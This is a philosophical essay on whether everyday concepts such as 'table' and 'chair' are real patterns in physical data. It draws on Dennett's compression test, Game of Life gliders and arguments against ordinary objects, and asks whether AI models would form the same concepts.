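# Are human concepts real patterns, and would an AI share them?

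## The two questions and the terms they need

People describe the world with concepts such as "table", "choice" and "diamond". None of these words appears in fundamental physics, which deals in particles, fields and forces, yet people who think in them predict a great deal correctly. Philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that everyday categories pick out real regularities in the physical world, while others hold that they are convenient illusions. AI has widened the dispute, because AI systems now build their own models of the world from data, and researchers want to know whether those models contain anything like the concept of a table. This matters in practice because a person can give a system a goal about diamonds, or check its reasoning about them, only if something in the system's model corresponds to diamonds. Researchers call the search for such correspondences ontology identification.

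A woman walks into a café, sees two free chairs and takes the one by the window because she wants light to read by. This description mentions a person, two chairs, a wish and a choice, and anyone who hears it can predict fairly well what she will do next, such as sit down and open a book. A physicist could in principle describe the same minute without any of those words, by listing the state of each of the roughly 10²⁸ atoms in her body and of every atom in the chairs, the floor and the air. Such a list would not even include the solidity of the furniture. In *The Nature of the Physical World*, the physicist Arthur Eddington (1928) wrote that a table, as physics describes it, is mostly empty space, with scattered electric charges whose combined bulk is less than a billionth of the table's (he meant the British billion, a million million).

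These are two levels of description of one scene. The particle account is the lower level. A category such as "chair" is a high-level concept because it does not appear in that account but depends on the particles listed there. Scientists routinely move between levels. For example, an engineer who models the airflow around an airliner uses variables for pressure and velocity but none for quarks. In *Reductive Reference*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that "our maps are multi-level, the territory is single-level", and then asked how a belief like "I am wearing socks" can be true if reality contains only quarks. One natural reply is that "socks" refers to a large family of quark arrangements, and the belief is true when the arrangement around the speaker's feet belongs to that family.

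An ontology is the set of things and properties that a mind or a model uses to describe the world. In *Pursuit of Truth*, the American philosopher Quine (1990) gave a rule for finding a theory's ontology. The rule is to put the theory's claims into formal logic, as statements of the form "there is an x such that…", and see what the theory allows as values of x. The claim "There is a free chair by the window" requires a chair among those values, but the physicist's list does not.

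The higher level depends on the lower one. An atom-for-atom copy of the café would also contain two chairs and a woman choosing between them, and she could not choose differently unless something about the atoms were different. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. High-level properties supervene on low-level ones when two things cannot differ in the high-level properties without also differing in the low-level ones. Philosophers usually presume that the dependence runs only one way, so she could have made the same choice with a few atoms in different places.

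For some properties, the copy must include more of the world than the object itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who reproduces an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. Her canvas must have the same shapes and colours as the original, but it is still a forgery and worth less at auction. Karen Bennett points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that the shapes printed on a dollar bill depend on the ink alone, while being a dollar depends on who printed it and where. Chairs may be partly like this, since whether a carved block is a chair or a sculpture can depend on what its maker intended.

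Supervenience means that the levels vary together, but it doesn't explain why they do. It can hold even when one level doesn't determine the other. For example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because it cannot vary at all and so cannot vary without a change in that colour. Supervenience also doesn't settle whether chairs are real. Someone who thinks they are and someone who thinks they are a useful fiction can agree that any exact copy of the café would call for the same description.

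### Real, shared, both or neither

That leaves two questions. The reality question is whether a high-level concept corresponds to a pattern in the lower-level description. The sharing question is whether a learner with different senses, needs or ways of learning would also come to use the concept. These questions are separate because competent observers can miss a real pattern, and they can also agree on a concept that doesn't correspond to one.

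Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and afterwards recall it with high accuracy. They do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, whereas a novice finds both boards equally hard. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used this case to argue that a pattern can be real whether or not a given observer notices it. Roughly, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. The novice sees a game position with the same order in it, but doesn't use that order to remember the pieces. Dennett added that creatures with different senses or interests might readily perceive patterns that people miss.

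In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have equal length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads that splay outwards. Two people who have never met will usually both mistake the second line for the longer one, because they have similar visual systems. Agreement between two learners is therefore evidence that a concept is real only to the extent that they reached it independently. Two copies of one system would agree on everything, including their mistakes. This matters for language models because they learn from text that people wrote. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on what concepts an advanced AI would form, raises the possibility that learning a human language already means acquiring the ontology in its words. If so, a language model's use of the concept "chair" is only weak evidence that the concept is real.

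### What a chair might be

Answers to the reality question fall into roughly four positions:

- High-level things are fundamental. Chairs and people are what there is, and talk of particles is a symbolic device for calculating how they behave.
- High-level things are real but derivative. A chair is a pattern in the particles, nothing over and above them, and no less real for that.
- High-level things are useful fictions. "There is a chair by the window" is strictly false, but it works well enough that people should go on saying it.
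- High-level things do not exist. A true account of the world would have no place for the category. This is eliminativism.

A person can take different positions on different concepts. The philosopher Paul Churchland is an eliminativist about beliefs, which is a more surprising position than eliminativism about ghosts.

Real patterns are hard to distinguish from useful fictions. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and two of his critics disagreed about whether those are real. Peter Smith considered them fictions because the attraction between Earth and Moon doesn't actually involve two point masses, though assuming it does gives a good first approximation. Fred Dretske thought they were real. Dennett replied by defining his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is as well defined as any centre of gravity but useless.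 Dennett thinks a centre of gravity counts as real because it helps represent real forces, and that its exact definition has little to do with it.

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, gave the wider dispute its best-known terms. His manifest image is the world as people encounter it, made up of persons and perceptible things. People refine it with careful observation and statistics, and it excludes only one kind of reasoning, which is postulating imperceptible things to explain how perceptible ones behave. That reasoning produces the scientific image, in which a human being is a complex physical system. The images clash because philosophers and scientists can present either one as the complete account of humans in the world. Sellars wanted to fuse them, as two eyes with slightly different views give one view in depth.

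The fusing is easier for some properties than for others. A ladder is a system of pieces of wood, none of which is a ladder, and this isn't mysterious because being a ladder just is having parts of certain shapes in a certain arrangement. Sellars contrasted this with a pink ice cube, which looks pink in every region, however small. No arrangement of colourless particles seems to add up to that. His principle was that if an object is strictly a system of parts, each of its properties must consist of properties of the parts and relations between them. By that standard, the café chair's being a chair looks unproblematic but its being red does not, so different concepts can get different verdicts even when they apply to the same object.

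Sellars also considered the argument that, because people find their way about by thinking in terms of coloured objects in space, that way of thinking must represent things as they are. He granted that this has force, but answered that the scientific image can explain the success too, since manifest objects are similar enough in structure to their scientific counterparts. This answer concedes that the particles making up a chair have a structure which the everyday concept tracks, and a defender of real patterns can argue that a chair needs nothing more to be real.

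### How a network comes by its concepts

Answering the sharing question requires comparing people with a different kind of learner, here mainly the artificial neural network. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The results form a new list, which goes to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces a prediction, such as the next frame of a video or the next word of a text.

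Training usually starts from random weights. A program compares the prediction with what came next, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with more examples, often many millions, and nobody has to write in a rule about chairs.

Suppose a network learns in this way to predict video from two cameras in the café. Whenever someone moves a chair, pixels change in both videos together, and a good way to predict both is to track the chair's position. The data contain only pixels, not that position. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but that is not directly observed. Statisticians name the latent variables in models they write by hand, but those in a trained network, if it has any, are unnamed, and researchers have to look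 for them.

Researchers can inspect the numbers that a network's units produce for a given input. This pattern of internal activity is the network's representation of the input. If a layer has a thousand units, the representation is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space, or a single unit, that interpreters treat as standing for one property. For example, the further a point lies along the "chair" direction, the more strongly the network's activity indicates a chair.

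A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from the network's activity. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activities, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A probe for chairs outputs "chair" when the result is above zero. The researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, leave the network itself unchanged, and test the probe on new examples. A high score on the new examples shows that the activity carries information about chairs, a category the researchers chose, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

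### The same predictions from different parts

Training of this kind corrects a network only through its predictions. Philosophers have good reasons to think that accurate prediction does not require every learner to have the same ontology. If it did, the sharing question would be settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a textbook example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. A receipt would show which the shopper bought, but Quine was interested in cases that no further observation could settle.

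In his simplest example, Quine reinterprets a theory in which "Tabitha" names a cat, so that the name stands for the whole cosmos minus that cat. He reinterprets every other term for bodies to match, so that "is asleep" now applies to whatever remains of the cosmos without some sleeping body. The wording of the theory stays the same, its true sentences stay true, and its predictions do not change, although it is now about entirely different objects. Quine concluded that objects serve only as "neutral nodes" in a theory's structure. He also thought it hardly fair to call these two theories rather than two versions of one theory. Similarly, swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output the same for every input. A researcher who had found the concept of a chair at one unit will now find it at the other, but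 this difference is unimportant.

Quine took an example of a deeper difference between theories from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere, and bodies shrink uniformly as they move away from its centre. Measuring rods shrink along with everything else, so both theories fit all possible observations. But the finite theory relies on a term, "centre of space", that has no counterpart in the infinite theory. Two AI models could likewise make the same predictions while one has a concept with no equivalent in the other, and relabelling their parts would not make them match.

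Quine left open whether every scientific theory has a rival that predicts the same observations, contradicts it, and is more than a rewording. (Exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics would be a rewording.) Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that every consistent theory has such a rival if it postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and a computer program could list its axioms. The result holds under several definitions of "same predictions" and of "same theory".

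The theorem has limited bearing on the sharing question because it establishes only that rivals exist, and a rival may be so contrived that no learner would ever arrive at it. Quine thought that a theory could be arbitrarily cumbersome and still match the predictions of an elegant one, and he was content to let simplicity decide such cases. He was troubled only by a rival as simple as one's own theory, and he admitted wavering over whether to call both true. Networks have a finite number of weights and a training procedure that reaches some solutions more easily than others. These constraints might lead networks and people to the same concepts, but they might equally lead them to different ones, because what is simple for a network need not be simple for a brain. Real training data are also finite, so two networks can agree on every example in them and still disagree on the next one.

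The natural abstraction hypothesis is the optimistic view that the world favours certain high-level concepts and that many kinds of mind will come to use roughly the same ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides the question by type of concept. For perceptible things such as dogs and chairs, its author doubts that a system that has learned to recognise them will move away from human concepts as it improves, since there may be no better way to tell what counts as a dog than by the features people already use. For physics and mathematics, the author expects strange new concepts, and points out that people have replaced the ancient Greeks' physics but hardly changed their idea of a dog. The essay reports no experiments, and its division is a conjecture about what learners will do, so testing it requires evidence from actual learners.

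## Gliders in the Game of Life: a test for when a pattern is real

If a pattern is real when it shortens the description of some data, we need an exact way to measure the length of a description. Dennett explained his measure with six printed frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed alternating runs of ten black dots and ten white dots to make five black squares in a line, which he called "bar code", and added random noise. The squares are almost perfect in frame D and still visible through heavy speckle in A and C, while F looks like television static.

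Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a person who can't see it. The simplest method is a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. It works for any frame, including static. A shorter message for frame D would describe the bar code and then list the few dots that break it. Dennett used the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description shorter than a verbatim copy. So a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

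Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system, one that can describe every possible 900-dot frame. This stops the sender from agreeing on the names A to F beforehand and sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and a system with a name for each needs names of up to 900 bits, so it is no improvement on the bit map.

### How much noise a pattern survives

The noise ratio is the share of dots that have the wrong colour. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 1% noise, there are about nine wrong dots, and listing them takes about 90 bits. At 10%, there are about 90 wrong dots, so the list takes about 900 bits and saves nothing.

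A better code goes through all 900 dots in order and reports whether each one matches the bar code. When mismatches are rare, a code can bundle long runs of matches together, so that each match costs much less than one bit. In the best possible code, an outcome with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits on average. At 1% noise, a match costs 0.0145 bits and a mismatch costs 6.64, so 891 matches and nine mismatches cost about 73 bits in total. For any noise share p, the average total is 900 × H(p), where H is the binary entropy:

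H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Share of wrong dots | Listing each wrong dot | Shortest average code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

At 25% noise, the level in frames A and C, the bar code is still a real pattern, although a sender who knew only how to list exceptions would conclude that it wasn't. At 50% noise, no pattern remains, because each dot is as likely to break the pattern as to fit it.

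These totals leave out the bits needed to describe the bar code itself. If that took 50 bits, using the pattern would save more bits than that in a 900-dot frame with up to about 36% noise. In a frame with a hundred times as many dots, it would do so with up to about 48.6% noise. So whether a faint pattern passes the test depends partly on how much data there is.

Patterns also come in degrees. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six checkerboard images with increasing noise, each 65 kilobytes. The compressed files grew from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally the full 65.

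### A world with one law

Dot frames stay still, but people mostly use concepts to predict things that change. For this, Dennett turned to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is a grid of square cells, each of them on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Time advances in ticks, and a cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are on now:

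- With exactly two, the cell stays as it is.
- With exactly three, the cell is on at the next tick.
- With any other number, the cell is off at the next tick.

This is the complete physics of the Life world. Anyone who knows which cells are on can calculate every later state without error. Some arrangements never change, such as four lit cells in a square. Others move, and the simplest of these is the glider, shown here over four ticks:

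```
start    tick 1   tick 2   tick 3   tick 4
. # . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .
. . # .  # . # .  . . # .  . # . .  . . # .
# # # .  . # # .  # . # .  . . # #  . . . #
. . . .  . # . .  . # # .  . # # .  . # # #
```

At the start, the leftmost cell in the third row has one lit neighbour, so it turns off. The cell to its right has three, so it stays on. The empty cell below that one also has three, so it turns on. After four ticks, the original shape is back, one cell down and one to the right. After eight, the glider occupies none of the cells it started in.

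Nothing moves at the level of cells, which have fixed positions and only switch on and off. People who watch Life on a screen use a different ontology, with objects that persist and move. They talk about gliders that travel and "eaters", which are arrangements that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves.

Thinking in gliders saves a lot of computation. A lone glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so after 4,000 ticks it will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally. Applying the rule to just the 25 cells in and around the glider would take 100,000 updates. But the shortcut works only if nothing gets in the glider's way. A few stray lit cells can break up a glider, and someone who tracks only gliders won't predict that.

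Enthusiasts have proved that gliders, eaters and similar parts could in principle form a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, a screen showing the whole pattern would be about three kilometres across.

A Turing machine built from gliders could play chess against itself. A viewer who recognised it as a Turing machine could stop tracking gliders and predict its behaviour from its symbols and internal states. A viewer who also realised that it was playing chess could ignore those states and symbols, work out White's best move, and predict which stream of gliders would encode it. Dennett compared this with calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. Each higher level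 of description adds a way for predictions to fail. Debris can wreck the machine mid-game, and the program may play a bad move, in which case the chess-based prediction fails even though every cell has obeyed the rule.

### Jones and Brown

Two people can also find different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. In Dennett's story, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as the bar code with a lot of noise, and sets his odds to allow for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but he needs to allow for only about 5% errors. Both get rich. Brown tells Jones that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that if it were an illusion he would be broke. Jones may even be earning more than Brown, because his method is so easy that he can place more bets.

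The betting test excludes patterns that people only believe they see. Astrologers have a highly developed system of patterns, but as Dennett observed, nobody has become rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others.

Several ontologies can be real in the same data. Which one a mind uses will depend on how much it can calculate, how dangerous its errors are and what it wants to predict. Dennett cited William Wimsatt's example of an insect-eating bird, which tracks individual insects, and an anteater, which averages over an area full of ants. The anteater's ontology contains something more like a quantity of ant than individual ants. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is easier and the errors are tiny.

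A learner with much more computing power than a person might use only patterns like Brown's. It could probably still understand Jones, since Brown's pattern is Jones's with more detail added. Dennett thought there were harder cases. Two people might agree exactly about what a machine will do but think it is running different programs, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He held that the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

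A mathematical result may limit this freedom. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's later book *Brainchildren* cites a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield about the best way to predict a process from its past. Roughly, the method is to group together all past histories that give the same odds for the future. These groups are the simplest set of states that predicts as well as possible, and apart from cases with zero probability, no other set is both as simple and as predictive. Two learners who wanted the best possible prediction, and had unlimited data and computing power, would therefore reach the same states. Jones wouldn't, because he prefers an easier method that makes more errors, and people and animals are usually in his position. The reviewer declined to say what the theorem means for Dennett.

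### Is the test too easy to pass?

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argued that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. His examples of patterns include stains on cloth and shapes in clouds. He also questioned the appeal to usefulness. If a useful concept is one that predicts well, an anti-realist can accept everything Dennett says about it. If it is one that matches an independent reality, Dennett must explain how the pattern relates to the physical level, and Engel complained that he consistently avoided doing so.

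The test is less permissive than this suggests, because almost all possible data contain no pattern worth mentioning. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ messages shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames can have a description that saves more than 10 bits.

Engel's demand for an account of the physical level is harder to answer. Dennett denied that a pattern needs a matching mechanism underneath it. To show this, he made another set of frames by scattering black dots around five centres, with no sharp edges. A program then repeatedly picked a strip three dots high at random and turned all its dots the majority colour. Edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like noisy bar code, although the program never printed ten black dots followed by ten white ones. He thought it could be reasonable to call both sets of frames bar code, even knowing that different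 processes had made them. This is convincing for dots and gliders, because we can trace exactly how the low-level process produces the pattern. It is less convincing for beliefs, which were Engel's concern, because nobody can yet trace how neurons produce them.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes further and argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He points out that any set of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. Oceanographers use this when they study the height of the sea. They attribute a smooth bulge, which makes the sea about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, to the Earth's rotation. They attribute differences of around 150 metres to uneven gravity, and much smaller ones to tides, currents and winds. For each of these patterns, the others are part of the noise.

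McAllister then argues that compression can't distinguish real patterns from bogus ones. Suppose a physical cause produces a pattern in an experiment, and the pattern compresses the data well. One could change the other causes at work so that noise obscures this pattern and a bogus one happens to compress the new data better. The compression test would then count the bogus pattern as the real one, even though the original cause is still operating.

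A defender of Dennett can accept this. Dennett's test is about whether a pattern exists in particular data, and he was reluctant to say that frame F contains an "indiscernible" bar code just because the same program made it. Some of the patterns McAllister describes also fail the test. Anyone can split a frame into a random string and a remainder, but sending the random string alone takes about 900 bits. On this reply, however, a failed test doesn't show that the world lacks such structure, since more data or less noise might reveal it.

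James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a stricter test because they thought Dennett's allowed too many patterns and made reality depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. McAllister quotes the definition from their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. In outline, a real pattern must do three things:

- It must support predictions beyond the data in which people first found it.
- It must have a more economical encoding than the bit map. Ladyman and Ross measure economy by "logical depth", which is roughly how much computation it takes to get from a short description back to the data.
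- It must be indispensable, in that no physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of lower depth.

McAllister objects that the indispensability condition relies on current physics to determine which devices are possible, when the aim was to find out what the world contains. He also thinks it allows at most one real pattern in any dataset, for no reason except convenience. This second objection seems too strong. The condition rules out a pattern only if a simpler one makes the same predictions, and Jones's simple pattern doesn't predict what Brown's does. Both could therefore pass, while an equally accurate but needlessly complicated version of Jones's pattern would fail.

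Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, relies more on agreement between different kinds of evidence. Physicists who doubted that atoms exist changed their minds when several unrelated methods gave the same value for the number of atoms in a given amount of substance. Geologists accepted tectonic plates after finding evidence in the magnetism of the ocean floor as well as in rocks and fossils. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is misleading here because a glider shows up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells. His requirement also bears on whether an AI would share human concepts, because learners with different senses have a better chance of finding something that appears in many kinds of data.

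### Is a scientific model a compressed record?

Millhouse, who made the checkerboard images, accepts that data contain a pattern exactly when they are compressible. But in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), he questions whether we can therefore treat a scientific model as a compressed record of a system's detailed behaviour. He argues that how data scientists actually work complicates this view and undermines the usual case for real patterns.

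The gas laws show why it matters whether a model is a compressed record. As Ladyman notes, they describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, although its particles can vary in something like 10²³ independent ways. Nobody can recover the positions of the molecules from those three quantities. The calculation with 900 dots, by contrast, assumed that the receiver could rebuild the frame exactly.

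Dennett allowed inexact descriptions. Frames A and C differ in many dots, but both fit "bar code with 25% noise", and for some purposes that is all anyone needs to know. Allowing such descriptions weakens the test, because someone has to decide which details matter. Ladyman answers that this doesn't depend only on our purposes. A physicist can treat a planet as a single point when calculating its orbit, but classical mechanics won't work for electrons, whatever the physicist's purpose.

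Millhouse's own criterion, from another paper, *Really Real Patterns* (2021), is based on how much interpretation a physical system needs before it can count as having a pattern. If a short program can translate the system's states into the model's states, the system has the pattern to a high degree. The Santa Fe Institute's account of the paper illustrates the danger of over-interpretation with a well-known experiment. To warn neuroscientists against reading too much into brain-scan data, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives.

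The chess machine in the Life world also shows how the criterion works. A single short key matching gliders to symbols works for every move of every game. Someone could also interpret television static as playing chess by matching each moment of static to a move from a famous game, but that key would need a new entry for every move, so all the chess would be in the key. Geometry Matters reproduces a passage in which Millhouse explains that interpretations are simpler when the physical states that stand for one state of the model resemble each other and differ from the rest.

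Dennett's rule against naming the frames already excludes the static, because the length of the key counts toward the length of the description. The two criteria give different results in other cases, such as when two chess programs always choose the same moves but calculate them differently. A record of the moves compresses equally well whichever program is running, so we can't use it to tell which one it is. Millhouse's criterion distinguishes them if the machine's internal states are much easier to match to the steps of one program than to those of the other.

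Millhouse criticises the idea of real patterns but supports it. In a University of Arizona interview, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), he defends it against the view that all scientific models are to some extent useful fictions. The interview was about a new volume of essays that he edited with Ross and another colleague. Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before he could, so others will have to answer his recent critics.

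### Fluids and electrons

Anyone who thinks that derivative things are unreal has to explain which things are still real. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) considers a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. One theory describes about 10²⁴ atoms and needs six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. Another describes a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary from place to place, and doesn't mention atoms. Physicists can derive the fluid theory from the atomic one, so the fluid theory isn't just a separate way of talking. But it still isn't obvious whether the box contains a fluid in addition to the atoms.

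Wallace objects to treating a fluid as all its atoms taken together, because the atoms are scattered through empty space while the fluid is continuous, and because physicists don't derive the theory of fluids from the theory of atoms by adding up parts. In the clearest derivations, the fluid corresponds to some of the broadest and most gradual variations in how the particles are distributed. A wave is an even clearer example, since it is a moving disturbance in the water and doesn't consist of any particular water.

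If the fluid is a convenient fiction because it is made of atoms, then atoms are fictions too, because they are made of electrons and nuclei. Wallace describes electrons as patterns in the excitations of quantum fields, and physicists expect even the best current theory of those fields to be an approximation to something deeper. Someone who rejects everything derivative would have to reject electrons, laboratories and physicists, and probably space and time. If chairs don't exist because they are missing from fundamental physics, then neither does anything scientists have ever confirmed.

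Wallace instead proposes that a high-level object is a pattern in lower-level things, and is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. By this standard, fluids and electrons are real. For fluids, this also provides the account Engel wanted, because the derivation shows exactly how the pattern depends on the atoms. Chairs have no such derivation, so the argument removes one reason to deny that they exist but doesn't prove that they do.

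Wallace is not satisfied with this idea, because if the pattern is there in any case, it is unclear what calling it "real" adds beyond a recommendation to use it. He therefore treats the mathematics as the primary description of the world, and talk of objects as a way to put that description into words. For example, one can take the density of a fluid at each point as basic and calculate masses from it, or take masses as basic and calculate densities. The equations are the same either way, and physicists don't ask which version is true. But whichever version one chooses, the atoms at large scales behave approximately as the fluid equations predict. Ladyman, unlike Wallace, applies real patterns at every level, without assuming that there is a lowest one.

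If Wallace is right, two learners who studied the same fluid might agree on its equations but divide it into different objects. Their disagreement would be milder than Jones and Brown's, because both learners would make the same predictions.

### How a brain might find its patterns

The ordinary human ontology must come from somewhere, and one theory of the brain suggests that people acquire it by compressing what their senses receive. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, begins with a practical difficulty. No general procedure can find the shortest possible description of a series, so the brain can't be using one. It could, however, compare a limited range of models by their total description length:

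total length = L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data given the model.

His example is the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he measures each model by counting the bits in its repeating unit and adding one bit for each error. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying the whole string takes 16 bits. Repeating "01101111" is therefore the best of these three models, but he doesn't list a better one, which is to repeat "01101110" twice. That makes no errors and takes only 8 bits. So a learner can choose the best model it has considered and still miss the pattern that fits exactly.

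According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain does something similar by predicting its sensory input and encoding only the errors. By Bayes' rule, the most probable model given the data maximises P(M) × P(D|M), where P(M) is the probability of the model before seeing the data and P(D|M) is the probability of the data given the model. If more probable things get shorter codes, as in the best code for the dots, this model also gives the shortest total description. On this account, an infant learns to see chairs because the concept shortens the description of what she sees and touches.

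Gładziejewski assumes that predictive coding describes what neurons actually do, though he acknowledges that some researchers treat it only as a useful mathematical tool. He also sets aside the question of which patterns are best for which learner, which matters most for whether an AI would share human concepts, because L(M) depends on what a learner can already express briefly. If evolution has prepared the brain to recognise faces, an infant needs very few bits to encode the concept of a face, while a network with random starting weights might need many more.

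## Tables and choices: arguments that everyday categories are illusions

Several philosophers accept that the concept of a table is useful but deny that tables exist. Mereological nihilism, the most sweeping version of this view, holds that smaller things never make up a larger one. A nihilist in the café thinks that there are particles "arranged tablewise" in front of her, but no further object made of them.

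Peter van Inwagen, in his 1990 book *Material Beings*, makes an exception for living things. He argued that things make up another thing only when their combined activity constitutes a life. So the woman in the café exists but her chair doesn't. He thought this was compatible with everyday remarks such as "there are three valuable chairs in this room", just as a follower of Copernicus can say that the sun has moved behind the trees. Pruss (2019), in *Ordinary language and "exists"*, agrees that such remarks are compatible with van Inwagen's view, but thinks that denying the existence of chairs still contradicts something nearly everyone believes.

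### The atoms already do everything

Trenton Merricks (2003), in *Précis of Objects and Persons*, argues from causes. His example is a baseball that breaks a window, but the argument works equally well for a table that holds up a cup:

1. Whatever the table causes, its atoms also cause by acting together.
2. The table is irrelevant to how they do so. It is not one of the atoms or a partner working alongside them, and neither the table nor the atoms make the other act.
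3. Effects do not regularly have two separate and sufficient causes like this.
4. So the table causes nothing.
5. If tables cause nothing, they do not exist.
6. So there are no tables.

Theodore Sider (2003), in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination?*, challenges premise 3 by asking what would be wrong with two such causes. On the theories of causation that philosophers hold, the atoms and the table can both be causes. For example, the cup would have fallen if the atoms had not been there, and also if the table had not been there. The table could not be a second cause if causation were a fluid that the atoms used up, but nobody holds that theory.

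Two causes would also be suspicious if they acted together only by coincidence. Someone who believed that every shooting involved two independent gunmen would have to explain why the two always fired at the same moment. But if atoms in this arrangement necessarily make up a table, it is no coincidence that the atoms and the table cause the same effects.

The remaining argument appeals to economy. If the atoms fully explain why the cup stays up, we don't need to add a table to the explanation. Sider thinks this objection is reasonable, but that it shows only that we can't argue for tables merely by saying that something must cause our experiences of them. He doesn't think it shows that there are no tables. Merricks does want to conclude that, and Halady argues that Merricks needs an independently motivated account of causation to keep his argument strong.

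A defender of real patterns can add that the table was never meant to be a second thing next to its atoms. Merricks defines atoms arranged tablewise as, roughly, atoms that would make up a table if there were tables. This definition uses the concept of a table to pick out the arrangements. He agrees that such arrangements exist, and he calls everyday beliefs about furniture "nearly as good as true". In *Replies* (Merricks 2003), he adds that cricketers can do without wickets provided they have little bits arranged wicketwise. So his argument allows for the pattern but denies that it amounts to an object.

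Merricks also makes an exception for people. He asks us to consider all of his atoms except those in his left index finger. While the finger is attached, these atoms don't make up a conscious being, or there would be two conscious beings in his chair. If someone destroyed the finger without changing the other atoms, those atoms would make up Merricks, who is conscious. He concludes that the arrangement of some atoms doesn't determine whether they make up a conscious being, and that people can therefore cause things their atoms don't already cause.

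Dorr (2002), in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, points out that replacing "baseball" with "human organism" turns the original argument into one against the existence of people. Merricks can block this only by claiming that some events among particles have no purely physical cause at that level, which is a large claim about physics to base on a puzzle about a finger.

### Where a table stops being a table

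Peter Unger denied the existence of tables for a different reason, which is that they have no exact boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011), by Daniel Korman, sets out this kind of argument for stones. For tables, it is as follows:

1. Every table consists of a finite number of atoms.
2. Nothing with fewer than two atoms can be a table.
3. If nothing with n atoms can be a table, nothing with n + 1 atoms can be one.
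4. So there are no tables.

Premise 2 rules out a table of one atom. Premise 3 then rules out tables of two atoms, three atoms and so on, up to any number. Unger accepted that there are physical objects between four and five feet across and denied only that any of them are pieces of furniture.

The usual reply is that "table" has many acceptable precise meanings, and our use of the word doesn't select one. Suppose the minimum is 10²⁰ atoms (about a milligram of wood) on some of these meanings and as high as 10²² on others. The café table qualifies on all of them, and a doll's-house table between those sizes qualifies on some. Each meaning has a number at which one more atom makes the difference, so premise 3 is false on all of them, although the number differs between meanings. Critics object that this only moves the sharp line, because there must still be a last case in which "this is a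 table" is neither true nor false, followed by one in which it is true.

Vagueness is less worrying if concepts are real patterns, because patterns also come in degrees. The noisiest frames of bar code give us no reason to think the cleanest one has no pattern. A vague concept can still be very useful for prediction if most of the things people meet are far from the borderline. Most objects in a café, for example, are either clearly tables or clearly not.

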